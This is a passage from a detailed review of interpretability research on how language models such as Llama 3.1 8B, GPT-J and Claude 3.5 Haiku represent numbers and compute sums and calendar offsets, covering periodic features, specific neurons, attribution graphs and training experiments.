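Feucht and colleagues examined Llama's mistakes on questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What day is three days after Friday?", with offsets of up to two full cycles. They numbered the months from January and the days from Monday, then sorted the questions by the sum before it wraps around to a new cycle.

| Sum before wrapping | Months correct | Weekdays correct | Hours correct |
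|---|---|---|---|
| Within one cycle | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| In the second cycle | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| In the third cycle | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

On a circle, "four months after January" and "four months after November" should be equally hard, because both are the same rotation from different starting points. But Llama is less accurate when the count runs past December. The size of the drop may depend on the wording. In tests by Engels and colleagues, the closely related Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 month questions, 78 of which run past December. Their scoring was also more lenient, because it compared only the valid months as possible answers.

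### Where two inputs become one answer

Feucht and colleagues first patched the whole residual stream at the last token. The offset ("six") arrives there at layer 15, the starting month or day follows by about layer 18, and the answer appears at layer 18. To separate these, they used distributed alignment search (*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, 2023), a form of activation patching that uses gradient descent to find a few directions in a vector and replaces only those.

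Suppose that the original prompt asks for two months after April and a second prompt asks for six months after October. If we transfer only the starting month, the model should answer December, which is two months after October. The patch is

h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁),

where h₁ and h₂ are the vectors from the original and the second prompt. R is a matrix with k columns, which are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Multiplying by Rᵀ gives the vector's coordinates along those directions, and multiplying by R turns the difference in coordinates back into a change to the full vector. The rest of h₁ stays as it was. Training adjusts R, and nothing in Llama itself, until the patched model gives the intended answers as often as possible.

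The table shows interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches that produce exactly the intended answer, just before and just after the MLP in layer 18. For each task, Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on another 512, with k no larger than 16.

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
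| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the accuracy for the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points. The two inputs are therefore available separately just before this MLP, and the answer just after it. Plain addition is a partial exception, because the search could not separate its two numbers nearly as well.

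The search selects directions by their effect on the output, so it could find the kind of misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues described. This is less likely because the patches are in the residual stream and because the same search on the same prompts gives very different results one MLP later.

These results show where the inputs combine but not how. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes distributed alignment search as a method that starts from a hypothesised algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network. The hypothesis here is only that a starting month and an offset determine the answer, which would also be true if the model rotated a circle of months.

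### The circle of answers comes later

If Llama added by rotation, the answer should lie on a circle of months or days as soon as the inputs combine. Feucht and colleagues looked for this circle with the probes Engels and colleagues had used. They found a circle for the starting month or day at its own token throughout the network. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer is available from layer 18. The probes covered only the five directions of greatest variance, so they could have missed a faint circle at layer 18.

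This timing may explain why other experiments on the same model found that moving along the circle changes the answer smoothly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits curves to Llama's weekday and month representations on similar questions. Distances along these curves correlate strongly with distances between the model's output distributions. But Gupta and colleagues point out that those experiments changed the representations at layer 28, close to the output, where the circle of answers is already present. When Gupta and colleagues moved a day around its circle at layer 2, the output changed in steps, as it would if the model converted days to numbers early.

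The patching experiments by Engels and colleagues showed that later layers can use the circle at the input to identify the starting month. Llama seems to use this circle as a label for the month and to do the addition elsewhere.

### Moving sums between tasks

Feucht and colleagues moved the answer at layer 18 from one task to another to find out what it consists of. They patched along all the directions they had found for addition and for a calendar task, which together make up at most 32 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. The searches for these directions had used only pairs of prompts from the same task.

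They first patched activations from addition into the calendar tasks. If Llama can read 14 as a month, patching "6+8=" into any question about months should make it answer February, the second month. The patch gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks. For months, it worked about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly without a patch. If Llama used a month code based on modulo 12, it would have no obvious use for the output of an ordinary sum.

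In the reverse experiment, patching "six months after August" into an unrelated sum should give 14 if Llama adds ordinary numbers. If Llama adds modulo 12, the patch should give 2, or at least the same number for every question with the answer February. Llama gave the ordinary sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. Questions with the same answer but different sums also led to different outputs. For example, the outputs differed for sums of 9 and 21, which both lead to September and would be the same point on a circle of 12 months.

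Llama often computes the right sum even when it answers wrongly. Among the month questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the patch revealed the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. Many of the errors on questions that run past the end of the year therefore seem to come from converting the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how the later layers do this conversion, so the step that would make the arithmetic modular remains unexplained.

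The extra 100 is also unexplained. Patching in a sum of 14 raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and sometimes 114 came out ahead. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama never needs a hundreds digit for calendar questions because the sums are small. The circles they found for the sum with probes all have periods that divide 100, so 14 and 114 share a position on every circle, and a model with only these circles couldn't distinguish them. The base-10 digit circles that Levy and Geva proposed would have the same problem if the hundreds digit were missing.

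The weekday results are messier, perhaps because weekdays have no standard numbering. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday questions into sums, the outputs were four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 rather than 1. In a separate experiment that changed the circles directly, the results were most consistent when they counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They had no good explanation for this. But the two numberings may be the same, because the second experiment used only the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, and these encode only a number's last digit. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11 and the next Monday is 12, with last digits of 0, 1 and 2. It is still unclear why Llama would number Monday as 5.

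### The 28 neurons

For every neuron in the layer-18 MLP, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of its output vector, d, lies within the directions that carry the answer:

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖.

A score of 1 means that the whole vector lies within those directions. With 16 directions, a random vector would score about 0.06. For addition, 28 neurons scored above 0.4, a threshold that the researchers chose by eye. Sixteen neurons passed the same threshold for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

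The researchers then set the 28 neurons to zero. In a second test, they kept these 28 and set the rest of the neurons in the layer-18 MLP to zero. The calendar results below are for offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons set to zero | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
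| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

Removing 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition by about 70 percentage points, while removing the other 14,000 or so in the layer lowered it by 8. This comparison is more convincing than one with 28 random neurons would be. Reversing the signs of the 28 activations reduced accuracy even further, to 3%. The neurons also mattered when the researchers reworded the calendar questions, for example by asking about the date of a deadline.

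The 28 neurons do not account for all of Llama's addition. The second test left every other layer intact, and those layers bring the two numbers to the last token and turn the sum into an answer. Without the 28 neurons, Llama still solved about a quarter of the additions, far more than expected by chance, so it must have other ways to get a sum.

The 28 neurons divide into clusters. Feucht and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all prompts with the same sum, and found that the averages rose and fell as the sum increased, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. They then compared each neuron's output vector with the directions of Fourier probes for every period from 2 to 150. The best match always had the same period as the neuron's activation, although the way the neurons were selected didn't guarantee this. The output vectors of different clusters were at right angles, so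 the clusters don't interfere with each other.

Within a cluster, the neurons' outputs add as vectors. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. On the circle of period 5, the cluster's combined vector should point to 144°, the position of every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. On the circles of period 10 and 20, the vectors should point to 72° and 36°. The measured vectors pointed in roughly these directions. Each cluster adds modulo its own period, so no neuron has to represent the whole sum. The toy networks also add on several circles at once, but Llama uses different periods, which come from decimal notation even when the question is about a 12-month year.

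The two period-2 neurons show why a model with large circles might also need small ones. The first fires when one number is even and the other is odd, and the second fires only when both are even. When Feucht and colleagues set just these two neurons to zero on questions about months, some of the probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

### Multiplication inside a gated neuron

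In GPT-J, nobody has isolated the operation that turns two number codes into a code for their sum. Llama's gated MLPs make this operation easier to see, because each neuron computes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h).

The vectors g and u determine what the neuron reads from the residual stream h. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative values close to zero.

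About 17 of the 28 neurons have what Feucht and colleagues call a split pattern on the calendar tasks, in which one reading depends mainly on the starting point and the other on the offset. In one period-5 neuron, for instance, the first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is high when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. When the model is asked for the time six hours after 15:00, both readings are high, and the sum, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1.

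The Clock algorithm needs products of this kind. If we ignore SiLU and suppose that one reading follows cos(wa) and the other cos(wb), where w is 2π divided by the period, the neuron computes

cos(wa)cos(wb) = ½cos(w(a+b)) + ½cos(w(a−b)).

The first term on the right is the wave that the model needs. The second depends on the difference between the two numbers and has to go. A neuron that multiplies the two sines produces

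sin(wa)sin(wb) = ½cos(w(a−b)) − ½cos(w(a+b)).

Subtracting the second product from the first removes the unwanted term and leaves cos(w(a+b)), which is the Clock's identity. In principle, a gated MLP can run the Clock even in its strict sense, because pairs of neurons can compute exact products despite the SiLU. For any x, SiLU(x) − SiLU(−x) equals x, so two neurons that share an output vector and have readings x, y and −x, −y together contribute xy.

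It is less certain whether Llama's does. A split neuron could also be one entry in a lookup table, responding when the start leaves a remainder of 0 and the offset a remainder of 1. But a full table for period 5 would have 25 entries, and Llama has only six neurons in this cluster, so they couldn't cover the table if each handled only one entry.

The parity neurons fit the Clock less well. The "even" neuron works more like a switch than a multiplier. It responds only to two even numbers, whereas a product of the two parities would be the same for two odd numbers as for two even ones. Its first reading depends on both inputs, but its second is negative on most prompts and varies little with either input.

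For plain addition, the evidence for the Clock is weaker still, because all 28 neurons have mixed patterns, in which both readings respond to both numbers. Products can still appear. If both readings follow cos(wa) + cos(wb), then multiplying them gives

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))² = (1 + cos(w(a+b))) × (1 + cos(w(a−b))).

The wave for the sum is present, but it is multiplied by a factor that falls to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, as in the Pizza algorithm. Other neurons could cancel this factor. Applying the test that Zhong and colleagues used on toy networks to the length of a cluster's combined arrow would show whether they do. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's terms, Llama's neurons add angles, but we don't yet know whether they use the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm or some mixture.

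The neurons' weights are the same in every task, so the mixed patterns may come from their inputs. The search for directions could not separate the two numbers in plain addition very well either. Llama may store them in overlapping directions or begin to combine them before layer 18.

### How far the circles control the answer

The neuron experiments show that layer 18 matters, but not that later layers use the circles. To test this, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition to predict the sine and cosine of the sum. They then used the probes' directions to change the model's answers to calendar questions. For a target sum n′, they rotated the model's point on each circle to the angle 2πn′/T and multiplied its distance from the centre by a factor α. The average output moved to the intended month, day or hour, even though the probes weren't trained on calendar questions.

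The steering needed α = 10, however, which made the circles ten times their natural size. It worked for most targets with the prompt "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". An effect that needs this much amplification supports the conclusion that later layers respond to these directions, though they probably also get information about the sum from elsewhere. This is a weaker conclusion than Goodfire's, which treats the steering as proof that the circles are "real computational objects used by the network".

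*Algorithms in a real LLM* (Yudin, 2026), a blog post that was not peer reviewed, independently repeated part of this work. Its probes found the same six periods at layer 18. Steering also worked again, and it worked better at half the published strength. It reached the intended weekday 65% of the time and the intended month 79% of the time at α = 5, compared with 45% and 66% at α = 10. But α = 5 is still five times the natural size, which is far outside the normal range.

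Yudin also deleted the 12 probe directions (a sine and a cosine for each period) from layer 18. Accuracy fell only from 92% to 86% on addition and from 69% to 67% on weekdays. In a second experiment in the same post, with newly trained probes, deleting 12 directions at layer 18 reduced weekday accuracy to about 25%. Yudin does not explain the difference. Deleting such directions from eight layers at once left weekday accuracy at 29%, slightly higher than after deleting them from layer 18 alone. The first experiment suggests that Llama barely needs the circles identified by the probes, but the results conflict, so the deletions can't yet settle how much it depends on them.

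The list of neurons is probably incomplete too. When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 28 neurons in layer 18, most of the new errors on addition involved two large numbers. They suspect their threshold missed some neurons with long periods.

### Shared number features in other models

Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B and warn that other models may work differently. But there is older evidence that numbers and calendar words share a decimal code in other models. In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues studied attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They tested heads on eight kinds of sequence, including numerals, number words, months, days and letters. They counted a head as a successor head if it favoured the right successor for more than half of the items. They found such heads in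 GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

In Pythia-1.4B, the team trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors that the main successor head receives. For numbers, the most important feature usually depended on the last digit, so 3, 13 and 23 tended to share one. The team then trained a linear probe to read the last digit from numerals between 0 and 500, and tested it on words and Roman numerals. The probe was right for 94 of 102 items. Among the months, it got only January and December wrong. It read October as 0 and November as 1, the last digits of 10 and 11, as one would expect if the model numbers the months in base 10.

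Gould and colleagues also edited these features. They took the vector for "fifth", removed the feature for 5 and added the one for 7, and the head's top output became "eighth". Such edits worked 89% of the time for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months when the new digit was at least as large as the old one. Edits to a smaller digit mostly failed. For the numbers 20 to 29, two-thirds of these edits gave a result ten too high, an error that resembles Llama's extra 100.

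A successor head does a much simpler computation than Llama's 28 neurons. It always adds 1, which on a circle of period 10 is a rotation by 36°. An attention head can perform this fixed rotation because it is linear, but adding two numbers that both vary requires a nonlinear step. Gould and colleagues also did not show that their ten digit features lie on a circle. A linear map could also send each digit's direction to the next digit's if the ten directions were unrelated.

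Weekdays were again the exception. The probe misidentified Friday, Saturday and Sunday, and editing the digit features did not work for weekdays at all.

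## Addition traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and whether the two accounts conflict

The studies so far examined the internal activity of GPT-J, Llama and other language models that anyone can download. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, was a commercial product, and only Anthropic's researchers could look inside it. They traced how it adds two-digit numbers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and most of the addition results. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) follows the same features into other kinds of text. Haiku correctly answered all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

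### Attribution graphs

A single neuron in a large model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for Haiku's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose units they call features. It resembles the sparse autoencoders that Engels and colleagues used to find circles of weekdays, but it predicts what each MLP adds to the residual stream instead of rebuilding the stream. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, of which only about 235 were active at a typical token.

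To trace one prompt, the team replaces the MLPs with these features and keeps the attention patterns that Haiku produced on that prompt. They also add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations. With the corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. The path from one feature to the next is now linear, so the direct influence of feature s on feature t is

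A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and these influences as arrows. The team removes the weak nodes and arrows, then groups similar features by hand.

### Two routes to 95

The main example is the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature at the equals sign does, Ameisen and colleagues plotted its activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers, as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. They found three main types:

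- **Add features** respond to one of the two numbers, such as any number that ends in 9 or any number near 57.
- **Lookup-table features** respond to a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9.
- **Sum features** respond to the result, such as a sum that ends in 5 or a sum near 92.

These features form parallel paths. On the path for the last digit, the features for a final 6 and a final 9 activate the lookup feature for that pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. On the path for approximate size, a feature for adding a number near 57 activates one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which then activates one for sums near 92. A third path carries an estimate of intermediate precision. Near the end, the paths combine to activate features for sums ending in 95, and Haiku answers 95.

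The estimate of 92 is 3 too low, but the answer is still correct because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Zhou and colleagues found the same division between size and remainder in GPT-2-XL.

The lookup features are necessary because of a limit on what one feature can compute. Suppose that a feature's input, before its nonlinear function, is a contribution from each number, f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b). Then

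f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4),

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature therefore also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't equal 5. No feature of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The model needs an intermediate step, and the lookup features provide it.

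Llama's gated neurons can avoid this limit because they multiply two readings. If one reading is a + b − 4.5 and the other is 5.5 − a − b, the neuron's output is positive only when the sum is 5. Lookup features may therefore be less necessary in models with gated MLPs.

### Reversing the features

The graph describes the substitute model, so Ameisen and colleagues checked the graph against Haiku itself. They set groups of features to the negative of their usual activation and measured the effect on later features and on the answer to 36 + 59.

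| Reversed features | Result |
|---|---|
| Number ending in 6 | Haiku answers 98 |
| Number ending in 9 | Haiku answers 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The size path weakens, but the last-digit path does not |
| Lookup feature for 6 and 9 | Likely answers spread over a range of 5 |
| Sum ending in 95 | Likely answers spread over a wider range |

We would expect the answer 98 if Haiku kept its estimate of the size but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the 9 should produce 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. Haiku answered 91 instead. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers to take such explanations "with a grain of salt".

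The result for the lookup feature is easier to interpret. Haiku still had a fairly good estimate without the last digit, and GPT-2-XL also stayed close to the right answer when Zhou and colleagues removed the fast waves from its attention outputs.

Some of the agreement between the graph and these experiments is automatic. The team kept the attention patterns fixed and directly set the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so one feature's direct effect on the next was almost certain to match the graph. Effects further along the path are a better test of the graph, and effects on Haiku's answer are the best test. The team also usually reported the choice of layers that gave the largest effect.

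### The same features in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 also fires in text that contains no plus sign. It fired in a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes, where Haiku had to predict that an observation that started at minute 6 ended at minute 45. It also fired in a table of steadily rising costs.

The most surprising example is predicting the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Its first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this prediction contained five features recognisable from ordinary addition, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and in years ending in 0. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected. Feucht and colleagues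 found similar reuse in Llama, where the same neurons add numbers, months and hours.

Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate step. For the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the correct continuation is 27. The features for 4 + 5 directly raise the logit of 9, the wrong answer. But when other features detect that a multiplication follows, the features for 4 + 5 also help activate the ones that lead to 27. Measuring only each feature's direct effect on the logits would miss this second role.

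### Haiku's mistaken explanation

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it had found the answer. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The team traced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. Part of Haiku's explanation is close to the truth, because it does combine the 6 and the 9. But the team describes no feature that carries a ten, and the estimate of the sum's size makes a separate carry unnecessary.

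Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Haiku having learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while it developed its method of adding during training without needing to be able to describe it. A model's account of its own arithmetic is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm it uses.

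### What the substitute may miss

Haiku's transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, so it missed a substantial part of what the MLPs do. The corrections make up the difference numerically but don't explain it, and a carry mechanism could be hidden there. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain them. Leaving the attention patterns unexplained probably matters less for addition than for many tasks, because in the open models attention mainly moves the two numbers to the last token.

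Even a perfect reconstruction could reach the right outputs by a different mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed a smaller 18-layer model and its substitute in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but increasingly different over further layers.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that they publish the successes. But the evidence on addition goes beyond one successful prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also studied the fixed connections between features that were active across the 10,000 sums, and most of these connections made sense. For example, features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

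The transcoder is trained to keep few features active, which makes it especially hard to compare the heuristic and Fourier accounts. When Engels and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on an artificial circle, it split the circle among several directions. Haiku's transcoder could similarly split a smooth code for the last digit into separate features for 6, 7 and 8. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, so their results can't show that Haiku lacks number circles.

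### One neuron, two descriptions

Nikankin and colleagues described GPT-J's important neurons as heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark described them as sums of waves. Both descriptions often fit the same neuron.

If a neuron reads a wave of period 2 that is positive for even numbers, and its nonlinear function sets negative values to zero, it fires only for even numbers. Similarly, a slow wave with its crest at 95 is highest for sums near 95, and a threshold turns it into a detector for a range of results. An invented neuron can combine the two, provided that earlier layers have already computed a wave for the sum:

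activation = ReLU( cos(2πa/2) + cos(2π(a + b − 95)/200) − 1.5 ).

The grid shows its activation for a few pairs of numbers.

| | b = 19 | b = 39 | b = 59 | b = 79 | b = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 34** | 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0 |
| **a = 35** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **a = 36** | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0 |
| **a = 37** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast wave makes the rows alternate, and the slow wave limits the activity to the middle columns. Someone who saw only the grid could reasonably conclude that the neuron detects an even first number and a result from 62 to 128.

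The lookup features can be translated in a similar way. The expression cos(2π(a − 6)/10) + cos(2π(b − 9)/10) equals 2 when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, and is at most 1.81 for any other pair. A threshold of 1.9 therefore turns the two waves into a lookup feature for 6 and 9 in that order. This doesn't require multiplying sines and cosines, so a table built from such features would use periodic inputs without running the strict Clock.

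Heuristics are easy to translate into waves, because five waves and a constant can reproduce any pattern in the last digit. A feature that fired equally for all numbers ending in 5, and for no others, would need all five. The Fourier account is therefore informative only if a few waves are enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fits for GPT-J's neurons partly meet this standard, since four periods preserved most of the performance.

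Some of Haiku's features don't fit a small set of waves. One raises the logits of numbers that start with 9, such as 9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999. These numbers share a first digit, but not a remainder or a size. A wave of period 100 with its crest between 90 and 99 would favour 190 to 199 just as much. Another feature favours "simple" numbers, such as small numbers, multiples of 100 and 360. Ameisen and colleagues consider features like the leading-9 one consistent with the remaining error in Kantamneni and Tegmark's approximation.

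### What the accounts share

The two accounts agree on most observations. In both, a small share of the MLP neurons performs most of the computation, many of these neurons respond to remainders or ranges, and several partial answers develop in parallel before combining into one.

The two accounts also overlap. Nikankin and colleagues write that some heuristics rely on Fourier features. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that match the heuristics, but they also describe these features as high- and low-precision versions of the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose. They suggest replacing the "bag" with a "Graph of Heuristics", because simple features feed into more complex ones. This corrects the idea that the heuristics are an unordered collection of votes.

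### Where they differ

The accounts still differ on whether the neurons share one code for numbers. In a pure bag of heuristics, a neuron for even numbers and a neuron for numbers ending in 6 could use unrelated directions in the number's vector. With a shared code, both would use the same few circles.

The evidence favours a good deal of sharing. In GPT-J, a helix with only eight varying functions carried most of the information the model needed about a number for addition. In Llama, the 28 addition neurons form clusters, each of which writes to the plane for one period. But the neuron fits leave a quarter of GPT-J's performance unaccounted for, and the Llama neurons come from a single layer.

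Whether the method counts as an algorithm depends partly on the definition. Nikankin and colleagues describe a bag of heuristics as imperfectly accurate and a genuine algorithm as robust. By that standard, the labels seem reversed, because GPT-J, which supposedly runs the Clock algorithm, often fails on two-digit sums, while Haiku, which supposedly combines heuristics, made no errors on them.

A model can use a lookup table and still be following an algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues point out that many people also memorise the sums of one-digit numbers. Column addition is still an algorithm when people use those memorised sums at every step. A better test is whether the model applies the same few operations to every pair of numbers. Haiku's last-digit path may pass this test, because it uses one lookup feature for 36 + 59, 16 + 29 and many other sums.

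The accounts also lead to different predictions about numbers a model has rarely added. Suppose 47 almost never appeared in a sum during training. With a shared code, every addition neuron could respond correctly to 47 as long as the model placed it correctly on the circles and the line. If each neuron had learned separately which numbers should activate it, many would respond wrongly to 47.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula also produced working vectors for numbers left out of the fit, which suggests a shared code. But GPT-J had seen those numbers in training, so this result doesn't show that the model itself generalises to new numbers.

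GPT-J's typical error of exactly 10 is consistent with both accounts, since it could come from misreading a shared periodic code or from weak support for the right range. The pattern of errors across problems would be more informative than their size. If a shared code placed 47 slightly wrong, sums with 47 should tend to be off in the same direction, whatever the other number. If one range heuristic failed, the errors should instead affect results in that range, whichever numbers were added.

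### An experiment to separate them

A direct test could use one of the GPT-J layers that start to combine the two numbers, such as MLP 14. Neurons in the same layer can't influence one another, so any response they share must come from their input.

1. Split the layer's important addition neurons into two random halves.
2. Using only the first half, find the eight or so directions in the layer's input that best explain how those neurons respond to different values of a.
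3. Run 36 + 59, but change the input along those directions to the values from 37 + 59. Leave the rest of the input unchanged.
4. Record the second half of the neurons, and compare the result with a change along the same number of randomly chosen directions that also distinguish numbers.

If the neurons share one code, the second half should respond as if the first number were 37. If they recognise numbers in separate ways, many in the second half should still respond as if it were 36. The first result would not show that the shared code is circular. To test that, researchers could rotate the input in steps of 36° on the period-10 circle, with matching rotations on the circles of period 5 and 2, and check whether the neurons respond to each last digit in turn.

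The same rotation could show whether lookup features are pieces of a circle. If a lookup feature for 6 and 9 comes from a smooth circle, its input should fall gradually as the rotation moves the first number from 6 towards 7, while the input to the feature for 7 and 9 rises. Halfway between, both features should receive about equal input. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for making attribution graphs of open-weight models, so researchers outside the company can look for such features.

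## Training experiments on where periodic number features come from

Finding circular representations of numbers in a trained model doesn't explain why the model learned them. To find the cause, researchers have to train models under different conditions and compare the results. Fu and colleagues did this with small language models, changing one factor at a time. The toy networks learned circles from a task in which numbers wrap around, with a penalty on large weights. Language models can learn a periodic number code from ordinary text, without doing any addition.

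### Changing the text

The basic model was the 300-million-parameter transformer that Fu and colleagues compared with the LSTM, trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text with Llama 3's tokenizer. They then trained new copies after changing the numbers in the text or limiting how much of the text the model could see at once:

- They swapped numbers between documents. The words stayed in place, but a run of numbers from elsewhere, in its original order, replaced the numbers in each passage.
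- They isolated numbers from each other. The text stayed the same, but a mask on the attention heads divided it into segments, and the model couldn't look from one segment into another. In the strictest version, each segment contained only one number token.
- They shortened the context from 1,024 tokens to between 2 and 64. With two tokens, the model can use only the previous token to predict the next.
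- They resampled the numbers, replacing each one with a random draw that preserved only how often each number occurs overall.

The table gives Cohen's kappa for a linear probe that reads the last digit from each model's number embeddings, where 0% means guessing.

| Training condition | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2% |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0% |
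| One number per segment | 45.0% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Swapped numbers | 28.8% |
| Resampled numbers | chance |

All the models had nearly the same Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, including the one trained on resampled numbers. The uneven frequencies of numbers in text are therefore enough to produce the spikes, but remainders are readable only if the training data preserves information about where each number occurs.

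Much of that information comes from the surrounding words. For example, a price is probably more likely than a page number to end in 9, so the words near a number help predict its last digit. Swapping the numbers removes this link, and the score falls by two-thirds.

The model with one number per segment never saw two numbers together, so it could not have learned to add them. Its probe still scored 45.0% for the last digit and 85.9% for parity. At least a weak form of the code can therefore develop without addition.

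The contribution of the other numbers is harder to determine. Fu and colleagues attribute the rise from 45.0% to 77.2% to interaction between numbers. But they placed the boundaries halfway between neighbouring numbers, so isolating numbers also shortens the context wherever numbers are close together. The mask also separates the parts of long numbers, since Llama 3's tokenizer splits 1995 into 199 and 5. Any remaining effect could come from lists, dates and ranges as well as sums. Training on text without worked arithmetic would show how much the sums matter.

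Fu and colleagues also trained word2vec on the same text, and its probe reached 29.3%. Word2vec learns only from which words occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues derived the circular arrangement of the months from the same kind of statistic. These statistics can evidently produce part of the number code too, though the transformer learned more from the same text.

The original model's number code was still incomplete. Its last-digit probe was right about 87% of the time. The last digit determines the remainder modulo 5, so calculating the remainder from that probe's output would give a kappa of about 84%, but the direct linear probe reached only 63.5%. The digits 2 and 7 have the same remainder but are on opposite sides of a circle of period 10, so a linear probe needs something else, such as a wave of period 5, to put them in the same class. That wave was probably weak in this model.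 In the large pretrained models, the probes for all three decimal periods were nearly perfect.

### The optimizer and the timing

An optimizer is the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. Fu and colleagues compared two, AdamW and the newer Muon, on three architectures.

| Architecture | κ with Muon | κ with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
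| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |

All six models learned a readable last digit, and neither optimizer is always better. AdamW updated the number embeddings even in the Muon runs, so the differences probably come mostly from how the rest of the network learned.

In the transformer, both the Fourier power and the probe's accuracy rose smoothly throughout training. Fu and colleagues contrast this with grokking in modular addition, where they say structured representations appear abruptly after a long period of memorisation. The contrast is smaller than they suggest, because in Nanda and colleagues' toy network the circles formed gradually and only test accuracy jumped, after the circles had formed. The important difference is that a toy network is trained repeatedly on the same few thousand sums and can memorise them, while the language model was trained on its text only once.

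The team also fine-tuned two of the language models on addition with six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The model trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on resampled numbers. This is weak evidence that readable remainders help, because resampling also removes everything else a model could learn about a number from text, including its approximate size.

### Addition without text

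Fu and colleagues next trained the same transformer from random weights only on addition. In one version, each number had up to nine digits and took up to three tokens. In the other, both numbers and their sum were at most 999, so each was a single token. They ran each version with both optimizers and two random seeds.

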